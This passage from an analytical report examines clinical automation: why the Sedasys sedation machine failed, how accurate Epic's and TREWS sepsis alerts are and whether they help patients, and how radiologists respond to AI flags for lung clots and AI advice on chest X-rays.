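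In March 2016, Gapinski reported the withdrawal in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. The company said it was concentrating on products with better prospects. A month earlier, it had announced that it would cut about 3,000 jobs in medical devices.

### The safety argument

Anaesthesiologists had objected to other people giving propofol long before anyone had trial data on Sedasys. In 2005 gastroenterologists asked the FDA to remove the statement on propofol's label that only people trained in general anaesthesia and not involved in the procedure should give the drug for anaesthesia or closely monitored sedation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005) records the society's defence of that wording.

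The case for the restriction is strong. Patients vary in how much propofol takes them from drowsy to unconscious, and propofol, unlike midazolam, has no antidote. If a patient stops breathing, someone has to open the airway and ventilate the lungs within minutes. The American Society of Anesthesiologists defines such a rescue as one performed by a practitioner proficient in airway management and advanced life support. Anaesthesiologists practise these skills all the time, whereas Sedasys users took an online course and worked through five simulated scenarios. If the machine prevented most emergencies, its users would also get little practice at handling the rest.

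Early experience gave this argument some support. At the first American medical centre to use Sedasys routinely, one of 244 patients needed mask ventilation. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but the larger FDA study would have counted this kind of event.

Anaesthesia staff often take patients far beyond deep sedation, so depth alone can't be the objection to Sedasys. In *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy*, brain monitoring showed that 118 of 119 patients given propofol in the ordinary way reached a depth consistent with general anaesthesia. Those patients had someone beside them who could manage their breathing. The concern with Sedasys was how quickly such a person could reach the patient, and the on-site rule dealt with much of that concern.

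Some anaesthesiologists supported the machine. Steven Shafer of Stanford chaired the panel of anaesthesia experts that guided its development. An anaesthesiologist writing on the medical blog KevinMD (2013) thought severe harm might be rare in properly selected patients, but added that the balance "looks different if the poor outcome happens to be yours."

### The financial interest

Anaesthesiologists also had a lot of money at stake. The Americus Times-Recorder put their fees at up to $2,000 for a colonoscopy, compared with $150 to $200 for each use of Sedasys. It cited an estimate that Americans spent $1.1 billion on anaesthesia services for colonoscopies in 2009. Some insurers had already stopped paying anaesthesiologists to give propofol for routine endoscopy.

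When approval began to look certain, the anaesthesiologists' society dropped its outright opposition and pressed for restrictive guidelines. It may have wanted to make a risky machine safer, or to keep as much work as possible for its members. A rule requiring an anaesthesia professional on site does both, so support for the rule doesn't reveal the motive. A doctor who has seen propofol go wrong and sincerely believes that nobody outside the specialty should give it can also have both motives.

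Anaesthesiologists stood to lose sedation fees, which is a reason to look for independent evidence but doesn't make their safety argument wrong. FDA reviewers, who had no such financial interest, raised the same concern about untrained users. The advisory panel shared some of the reviewers' worries about oversedation but still favoured approval.

The machine's supporters had interests of their own. Johnson & Johnson wanted sales, and gastroenterologists and hospitals could gain from faster recovery. ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, one of the four users, expected to go from 15 procedures a day in each colonoscopy suite to 17 or 18. It was also considering cutting a nursing shift in the recovery room.

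### Other reasons it may have failed

Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's design. It could automatically reduce the dose but not increase it, it gave the drug too slowly for short upper endoscopies, and its approval covered nothing deeper than moderate sedation. They say it failed to satisfy patients and clinicians, although physicians in the trial scored it higher than the usual drugs. Both could be true if Sedasys was better than midazolam but still disappointed people used to the deeper sedation that anaesthesiologists provide.

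*SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara, 2014) noted before the launch that these procedures often require deep sedation and warned that the machine might even raise costs. The alarms could also be tiresome. During a colonoscopy in Toledo, they repeatedly went off over a patient's oxygen level, and a nurse had to keep telling her to breathe deeply. The reporter thought an anaesthesiologist would probably have tolerated the same readings.

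Sedasys was also hard to justify financially. If an insurer was paying the anaesthesiologist, the insurer would save that fee, but the hospital would have to pay for Sedasys. If the hospital had been using midazolam, Sedasys was an added expense that it could recover only through faster turnover. The on-site rule reduced the savings further and excluded clinics with no anaesthesia staff, which might have needed the machine most. NCSES's *Case study*, a summary by the US government's science statistics agency, concludes that Sedasys did not make financial sense for most hospitals. It cites both the society's opposition and the machine's limits as causes, but does not test how much each mattered.

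Several comparisons could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists protected their income | More opposition where they earn a fee per patient than where they have a salary |
| Anaesthesiologists feared for patients | Similar opposition under both kinds of pay, and less after good data on rescues |
| Sedation was too light or slow | Gastroenterologists who had the machine used it less over time |
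| The on-site rule made it uneconomic | Better sales in countries without the rule |
| Hospitals paid while insurers saved | Better sales where one organisation runs the hospital and the insurance |

Europe and Canada approved Sedasys in 2010, so sales figures from there would be especially useful evidence. Minutes of hospital purchasing meetings could also show who objected and why. Without such evidence, the machine's narrow use and poor finances seem enough to explain its weak sales, even without anaesthesiologists' opposition. That opposition may still have hurt sales indirectly by encouraging the FDA to impose the on-site rule, though the agency justified the rule with the trial's results.

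### What patients lost

No study has measured how the failure of Sedasys affected patients. The trial suggests that switching 10,000 colonoscopy patients from the usual drugs to Sedasys would have spared about 1,000 of them an episode of low oxygen. Low oxygen caused no serious injuries in the trial, so a single additional death with Sedasys could outweigh that benefit. But the machine might have prevented deaths, since the usual drugs carry risks too. One patient who received them in the trial needed help breathing with a bag and mask.

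Patients would also have recovered faster. Michael Basista, a gastroenterologist in Toledo, said that people given midazolam never remembered what he told them in recovery, whereas Sedasys patients were alert enough to discuss their results. For patients who would otherwise have had an anaesthesiologist, the likely benefit was a smaller bill, but they would have taken on a risk that nobody had measured.

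Target-controlled infusion uses a different kind of automated pump to give propofol. The clinician chooses a drug concentration and a computer model calculates the rate needed to reach it. Mahmoud and Mason described the method as routine in many countries but not in the United States. *Propofol-based deep sedation for colonoscopy* covers 3,106 patients who received propofol this way. Most of these pumps get no feedback from the patient, so a clinician has to watch the patient and adjust the target. The pumps help the person who would normally give the anaesthetic, whereas Sedasys was meant to let someone else give it.

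## Sepsis alerts from Epic's model and Johns Hopkins's TREWS

Sepsis software identifies hospital patients who may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Unlike Sedasys, it doesn't treat patients, and doctors and nurses decide what to do. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

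Patients with sepsis are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early, so a delay of a few hours can matter. But the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the early symptoms are vague. A fever with a fast pulse may mean sepsis or a minor infection. Treating everyone who might have sepsis would also do harm, because antibiotics have side effects and fluids can overload a patient with failing kidneys. That risk is why one nurse refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient after an alert.

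Older software used fixed rules to detect sepsis, typically alerting staff when a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ damage. To build a predictive model, developers mark which patients in past records developed sepsis. A computer then works out how much weight to give each item in the record, such as age, blood pressure, test results and drugs, to distinguish those patients from the rest. The hospital's software applies the resulting formula to every current patient, typically every 15 or 20 minutes, and produces a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert if the score reaches the threshold the hospital has chosen. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alerts.

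### Epic's first model

Epic Systems' chief executive says its medical record software serves 54% of American patients. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% in this test, and that 12% of its alerts were true positives.

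The model flagged 18% of all patients, or about 180 of every 1,000. Of those 180, 22 had sepsis, and the model missed another 44 patients who had it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each. The model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in just 7% of the patients who had it.

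Epic replied that the model was meant for patients who are harder to recognise and that each hospital has to choose its own balance of missed cases and false alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold would have reduced one of these errors but increased the other.

The University of Michigan had already paused the alerts before these results came out, because nurses reported too many of them, according to the news site EHRIntelligence. The pause came in April 2020, three to four weeks after the university admitted its first COVID-19 patient. COVID-19 also causes fever and fast breathing, so a model developed before the pandemic could easily flag it as sepsis.

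Epic's model gave doctors almost no warning of sepsis in two Houston emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. Only 7.6% of patients with an alert developed sepsis within the next six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis during their stay, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

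### Warnings about what doctors already suspect

A model can look accurate because it relies on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen) and perhaps an antibiotic. These orders often enter the record before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Epic's first model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so prescribing one could raise the score and set off an alert about a condition the doctor was already treating.

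Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They first used each patient's highest score to calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They then repeated the calculation using only earlier scores.

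| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were true | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations, so a patient with an alert in the last row was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

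That criticism may be slightly too harsh, because early scores are based on less information regardless of what the software has learned. The researchers also counted lactate tests and intravenous fluids as signs of suspicion, though doctors order both for other reasons too. Still, in 85% of sepsis cases at least one of these signs came before the patient met the criteria, so a warning that depends on them will usually be late.

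A doctor can dismiss a true sepsis alert without harming the patient if the patient is already on antibiotics. An audit that compared alerts with diagnoses would still record that the doctor rejected a correct warning.

Hospital records can't easily show when the software detects sepsis that clinicians miss. Researchers usually identify sepsis from records by looking for organ damage together with a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated for it would therefore count as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient would count as false.

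### Where the 13% comes from

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The article cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) for this figure, but the study's main text does not contain it. The study compares six scores that predict death or transfer to intensive care at Yale New Haven Health, none of which is Epic's sepsis model.

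The number seems to come from a webinar described in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven and one of Edelson's co-authors, said that the sepsis model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13% of the alerts. Her talk was about the success of a competing tool, eCART, at Yale New Haven. AgileMD sells eCART, and Edelson co-founded the company.

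The figure may well be accurate, but it is a hospital's internal count published by a competitor, with no definition of "acknowledged". Staff might acknowledge an alert by clicking a button or by going to see the patient. The count may also include the same alert several times, once for each recipient. In the kidney-alert trial at Yale New Haven, seven clinicians could receive the pop-up for a typical patient. If seven people got a sepsis alert and one dealt with it, the acknowledgment rate would be 14% even though nobody had neglected the patient.

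Mirugwe also writes that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients "in 87% of cases", but this misreads Kamran's AUROC of 0.87. The model's sensitivity was 79% over the whole stay and 20% before staff suspected sepsis.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

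*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each health system so that the software caught 60% of sepsis cases. Sepsis developed in 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

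The new version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the AUROC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients the new version correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. Doctors who learned from the first version that sepsis alerts arrive too late would therefore be wrong to assume the same of the second.

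These figures exclude some of the hardest patients, those who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the software is unreliable that early without a blood count. They made up 10% of sepsis cases in one health system and 30% in another. The alerts were also live, so an alert could have prompted the culture and antibiotics that then helped classify the patient as having sepsis, although sepsis rates did not change after the switch. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

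### One true alert in seven, or one in 25

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of live alerts by studying three Boston-area hospitals that ran the second version silently in 2024, so staff never saw its scores. The hospitals used the model without local adjustment, at a threshold of 25. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the 31,951 hospitalisations (3.3%).

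The researchers counted alerts by patient and by prediction. To count by patient, they used the highest score from each stay in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. To count by prediction, they looked at every patient once an hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

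A patient's score might stay above the threshold from the second hour in hospital until sepsis begins at hour 30. Counting by patient gives one true alert. The hourly method gives 8 true warnings and 20 false ones, because only the last 8 of the 28 hourly checks fall within eight hours of the sepsis. A patient who stays above the threshold for two days and never develops sepsis adds one false alert to the count by patient and dozens to the hourly count.

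| | Counted by patient | Counted by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were true | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Acting pays if the benefit exceeds the harm by | 5.9 times | 24 times |

The last row applies the act-or-ignore threshold from the start of this report, *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The two values of *p* suit different decisions. A hospital choosing patients to watch for the rest of their stay can use 14.5%. A doctor responding to an alert needs the probability that the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours, and 4% is much closer to that. But 4% is an average, and the share of true alerts was higher at the very start of the stay and then dropped sharply, so an alert soon after arrival deserves more attention than one on the third day.

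Whether an alert is worth acting on also depends on what acting involves. If it means a ten-minute bedside check, staff would spend about 70 minutes on checks for each true alert when 14.5% of alerts are true, and more than four hours when 4% are. An hour seems reasonable for catching a case of sepsis early, but four hours might not be on a night shift with two nurses, because other patients would go without care. Giving antibiotics based on the alert alone is much harder to justify, since at 4% a doctor would treat 24 patients unnecessarily for each one who needed treatment.

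Both thresholds would double if staff were already treating half of the patients with true alerts.

Wong and colleagues found similarly low figures when they counted by prediction. Between 2% and 5% of predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 4 or 12 hours. They recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period after the first, such as eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this and found that the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, so the silent period suppressed the later, correct alert. A hospital could let an alert through during the silent period if the score rose sharply, but neither study tested that.

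### TREWS, which waited for a visible sign

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. Like Epic's models, it calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the medical record, but it also asks a clinician to record whether the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals and had a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, most of them within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

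Clinicians therefore disagreed with most TREWS alerts too, but they looked at nearly all of them first. The 38% isn't directly comparable with the 12% for Epic's first model, because researchers at Michigan checked afterwards which patients had met a definition of sepsis. The TREWS figure is based on the opinions of clinicians who had just seen the alert and may have been swayed by it.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. The previous alert there had used fixed rules, and one physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. TREWS avoided some of that frustration because its developers, at clinicians' request, held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ damage. This reduced the warning time somewhat, but it gave doctors who went to the bedside something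 to confirm or rule out.

The interviewees didn't understand how the model worked, and most didn't mind. They trusted it because they had seen how it performed on different kinds of patients, colleagues had recommended it, or they had seen how the developers tested it. They could also question the developers and have the sensitivity of the alerts adjusted. Some worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. They said that clinical trials would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, or that dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis would.

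These are the views of 20 people at a hospital where the system had gone well, and the study's authors include the system's developers.

### Did ignoring the alerts kill patients?

In a 2022 study of TREWS, Adams and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others, by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms (9.4% to 27.0%). These figures imply a death rate of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

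Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly, and the patients who got a quick response may have differed from the rest. The results therefore do not establish that ignoring the alert killed about 3 in every 100 of these patients.

Suppose confirming an alert has no effect. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 are obvious cases, and 10% of them die. The other 400 are unclear cases, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the unclear ones.

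| | Obvious cases | Unclear cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 480 | 160 | 80 of 640 (12.5%) |
| Not confirmed promptly | 120 | 240 | 60 of 360 (16.7%) |

Prompt confirmation has no effect in this example, yet it appears to cut deaths by 25%, a bigger difference than Adams and colleagues found. Statistical adjustment can correct for age, test results and other recorded facts, but it can't fully correct for how puzzling the patient seemed to the doctor, because nobody records that. Staffing causes the same problem. On an overstretched ward, both alerts and calls for help go unanswered for longer, and patients may die for reasons unrelated to the alert.

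The comparison would instead understate the benefit of a quick response if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rated the study at serious risk of bias, mainly for this reason. Of the nine studies in their review, it was the only non-randomised one to get that rating. They point out that prompt confirmation could depend on how the illness progressed, how clear the diagnosis was and how many staff there were.

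The study also included only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out any harm from unnecessary treatment of people with false alerts. It doesn't compare hospitals with and without TREWS either. Faster treatment plausibly saved some of these patients, because early antibiotics help in sepsis, but the study can't show how many.

### Trials that assigned the alert at random

Taj and colleagues searched for studies of AI decision support in general medicine up to the end of May 2026. Their review includes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, from 2022 and 2024.

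The stronger trial took place in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, and included 598 patients with sepsis. For 285 of them, the medical record displayed a flag that did not interrupt the doctor, and a message went automatically to a pharmacist. The other 313 received standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Over the following 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for patients who received standard care. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at low risk of bias.

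Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* shows that the alert came from Epic's model. The results appeared in the same year that Epic released its second version, so the trial almost certainly tested the first, which had performed badly in Michigan. However, the trial tested the model and the pharmacist's involvement together. It was also small and confined to one emergency department, and it doesn't show that the alert prevented deaths.

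The 2024 trial, at a hospital in Thailand, compared a machine-learning alert with a conventional rule-based one in 574 emergency patients with sepsis. With the machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the rule-based alert. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. Taj and colleagues had some concerns about this trial, partly because staff knew which alert they had and the researchers randomised shifts instead of patients.

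Larger claims about deaths come from studies with weaker designs. A before-and-after study with no comparison hospital found that the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) after two emergency departments run by the University of California, San Diego, launched an alert called COMPOSER. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, but pooling can't remove a bias that the original studies share.

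### Accuracy or workflow?

Mirugwe suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's first model largely because clinicians helped design it. That probably made a difference, but the inaccuracy of Epic's alerts is enough to explain why clinicians at Michigan got so little from them. Before anyone there suspected sepsis, the alerts were no better than chance, and an easier-to-use screen or more training would not have made them informative.

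The MetroHealth trial complicates this explanation, because the same model seems to have helped patients there. Epic's first model may have performed better in that emergency department than at Michigan. An alert may also help some staff but not others. A doctor who has just ordered a culture learns nothing from a sepsis warning, but a pharmacist who gets the same warning can start preparing the antibiotic. If so, a model that detects doctors' suspicions could still speed up sepsis treatment, despite being a poor tool for recognising the condition.

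The number of alerts each clinician receives also matters. About 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were true, within the range for Epic's second version, but each nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses acknowledged nearly all of these promptly. It contrasts this with a general early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals, which produced 175,357 alerts in a year, more than 100 a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the score had no significant effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

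TREWS waited for organ damage before alerting, which would have removed some false alerts and also gave doctors something to check. Either change could have contributed as much as the other to the high rate of evaluation, so the effects of accuracy and workflow are hard to separate.

The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied offer a cleaner comparison, because they replaced the first version of Epic's model with the second and changed nothing else about the alerts. If accuracy was the main obstacle, staff there should have responded to more of the alerts after the change, and patients should have received antibiotics sooner. Wong and colleagues did not study either outcome, but the hospitals' records should show whether this happened.

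## Radiologists who disagree with AI about lung clots

Radiologists' disagreements with AI should be easier to judge than doctors' dismissals of sepsis alerts, because anyone can look at the same scan again. A sepsis alert concerns a patient whose condition changes by the hour, so it is often hard to tell afterwards whether the doctor was wrong to dismiss it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied radiologists' disagreements with AI in everyday work. They collected 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of an academic health system. The system introduced AI for detecting lung clots site by site, from August 2019 to July 2022.

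A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, often after travelling from a vein in the leg. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding, so diagnosing a clot that isn't there is also dangerous.

To look for a clot, staff inject a dye that makes blood vessels appear bright white on a CT scan. A radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark patches where something blocks the dye. The AI checks each scan as it joins the radiologists' queue. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

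The AI's reordering of scans seldom mattered because the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of them by the time the alert arrived. In practice, the AI was a second reader. The average time from order to diagnosis for patients with clots rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours.

### 33 disagreements in every 1,000 scans

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 scans. The table shows how often the two agreed, per 1,000 scans.

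| | AI flagged a clot | AI saw no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist diagnosed a clot** | 89 | 16 |
| **Radiologist saw no clot** | 17 | 878 |

The average radiologist agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this gap as a sign that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily, but it would appear even if radiologists trusted both results equally, because most patients have no clot. The two kinds of disagreement are about equally common, but radiologists rejected 17 of only 106 flags, while they diagnosed a clot in 16 of 894 unflagged scans. There is a similar gap when the AI's results are compared against the radiologists' diagnoses, as the AI flagged 85% of the scans in which radiologists diagnosed a clot and left 98% of the others unflagged.

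Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They continued to diagnose clots in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had not flagged.

Some radiologists remained much more sceptical than others. Radiologists at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% two years later and 50% after five years, by which time the median radiologist rejected none. Part of this spread is probably due to chance. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, which would produce about 32 flags, or fewer than one each. Someone who gets two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. The 42 busiest radiologists, who read about three-quarters of the scans, rejected 16% of flags on average, almost exactly the overall rate.

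The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the pointer over the AI's preview image before signing the report. They divided the radiologists into four groups by this measure.

| Average share of flags the group hovered over | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 26% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 19.2% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the AI, while the last examined its evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. But radiologists in the last group may have already decided there was no clot, which would have given them more reason to check what the AI marked. Either way, a hospital that saw only the 19% rejection rate couldn't tell whether a radiologist was ignoring the flags or studying them.

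### Who was right?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no independent reading of the disputed scans, although the scans could be read again. Instead, they looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) did. Going by the published percentages, radiologists had rejected an AI flag on the first scan for about 26 of them.

On the second scan, the radiologist's reading and the AI's result were both positive for a clot in 8 of the 26 patients and both negative in 17. The radiologist appears to have missed clots on the first scan in those 8 patients, although some could have formed later. The AI's original flags were probably false in the 17 patients with two negative results, but a small clot can dissolve on its own between scans.

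About 48 of the rescanned patients had a clot that only the radiologist had detected. In 26 of them, neither the radiologist nor the AI detected a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may still have been right the first time, because patients diagnosed with a clot normally get a blood thinner, and the clot may have gone. Even when both had detected a clot on the first scan, both detected one on only 36% of the repeat scans. Patients who died or went to another hospital before a second scan are not included.

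Death rates don't settle the question either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced. This is true of deaths within a year (11.7% of patients before and 11.8% after), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would explain. The AI may not have caused this increase. The figures are not adjusted for differences between patients, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and COVID-19 arrived within months of the first installations.

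Harm from rejected flags would be hard to detect in such figures. If all 17 rejected flags per 1,000 scans were real clots, and missing them raised the risk of death from 10% to 30%, there would be three or four avoidable deaths per 1,000 scans, less than half the unexplained increase. The real number is probably much lower, because some of the flags were false.

Studies that compare radiologists and AI with a reference standard have reached different conclusions about which is usually right when the two disagree. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a three-centre study, the AI missed 7 clots and raised 36 false alarms. Radiologists working without it missed 17 clots and reported 12 that weren't there. If the two never made the same mistake, the radiologists would have disputed 53 of the AI's flags and been right about 36 (68%).

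Langius-Wiffen and colleagues got a contrasting result. Across 3,316 scans, the AI missed 23 clots and radiologists missed 60, according to *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in CTPA-based pulmonary embolism detection*. The AI's specificity was 99.9%, so it raised hardly any false alarms, and a radiologist who disputed one of its flags would nearly always have been wrong. A hospital therefore has to find out how well its own software performs before it can judge whether its radiologists are right to overrule it.

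Some of the recorded disagreements may not be real, because Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used language-processing software to find the diagnosis in each written report, and such software can miss a diagnosis. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* used the same approach for clots found by chance on heart scans, and found 17 mismatches between the AI and the reports. A second reading confirmed a clot in 12 of the 17, but in two of those 12 the radiologist had reported the clot and the language software had missed it.

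The disputed clots may also be smaller than most. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA* found that AI made more errors in the small outer branches of the lung arteries. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT*, reviewers re-examined seven flags that had seemed false and found that three marked real clots, each isolated and in one of the smaller branches. Missing one of these is probably less dangerous than missing a clot in a main artery, so treatment has less benefit to weigh against the risk of bleeding.

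The best way to find out who was right would be for specialists to reread the roughly 940 scans where the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, mixed in with other scans, without knowing what either had concluded.

### Learning or giving in

Rejections may have fallen from 30% to 12% because radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or because they gradually stopped checking it, which would be automation bias. The rejection rate alone can't show which explanation is right, just as an override rate can't show whether the overrides were correct.

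Another possibility is that the AI raised fewer false flags later in the study, in which case radiologists could have rejected fewer without changing their habits. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans overall. If that share was constant, the extra flags that radiologists accepted by the second year should have added almost 2 diagnoses per 100 scans, to a base of about 10. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate. The interface improved during the study, although the researchers say that the core functions stayed the same. A count of flags for each year would help to show whether the radiologists' habits or the AI's flags changed.

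Hospitals could test for automation bias directly by occasionally attaching a wrong flag to an old scan, much as Dratsch and colleagues did in their mammogram experiment. If radiologists had learned to judge the AI's flags, they would still reject most of the planted ones.

### Why better information didn't help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which they could check radiologists' answers. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. They used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

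Five experienced chest specialists provided the answers treated as correct. A condition counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Expert opinion can be wrong, but unlike follow-up scans it was available for every patient.

The AI, an algorithm published in 2019, gave a probability for each condition based only on the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's narrowed by 18%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

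To measure how much weight the radiologists gave the AI, Agarwal and colleagues used 68 of them who had judged the same X-rays with and without it. For 33 of these, at least two weeks passed between readings so that they would be less likely to remember the case. The method works with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and new evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

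log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Someone who correctly combined their own judgement with the AI's would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.88 to their own judgement (*d*) and only 0.26 to the AI (*b*).

Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 20% probability, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 8. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at only 34%.

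This is under-reliance, but it can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate, because someone who moves too little toward the right answer still gets closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

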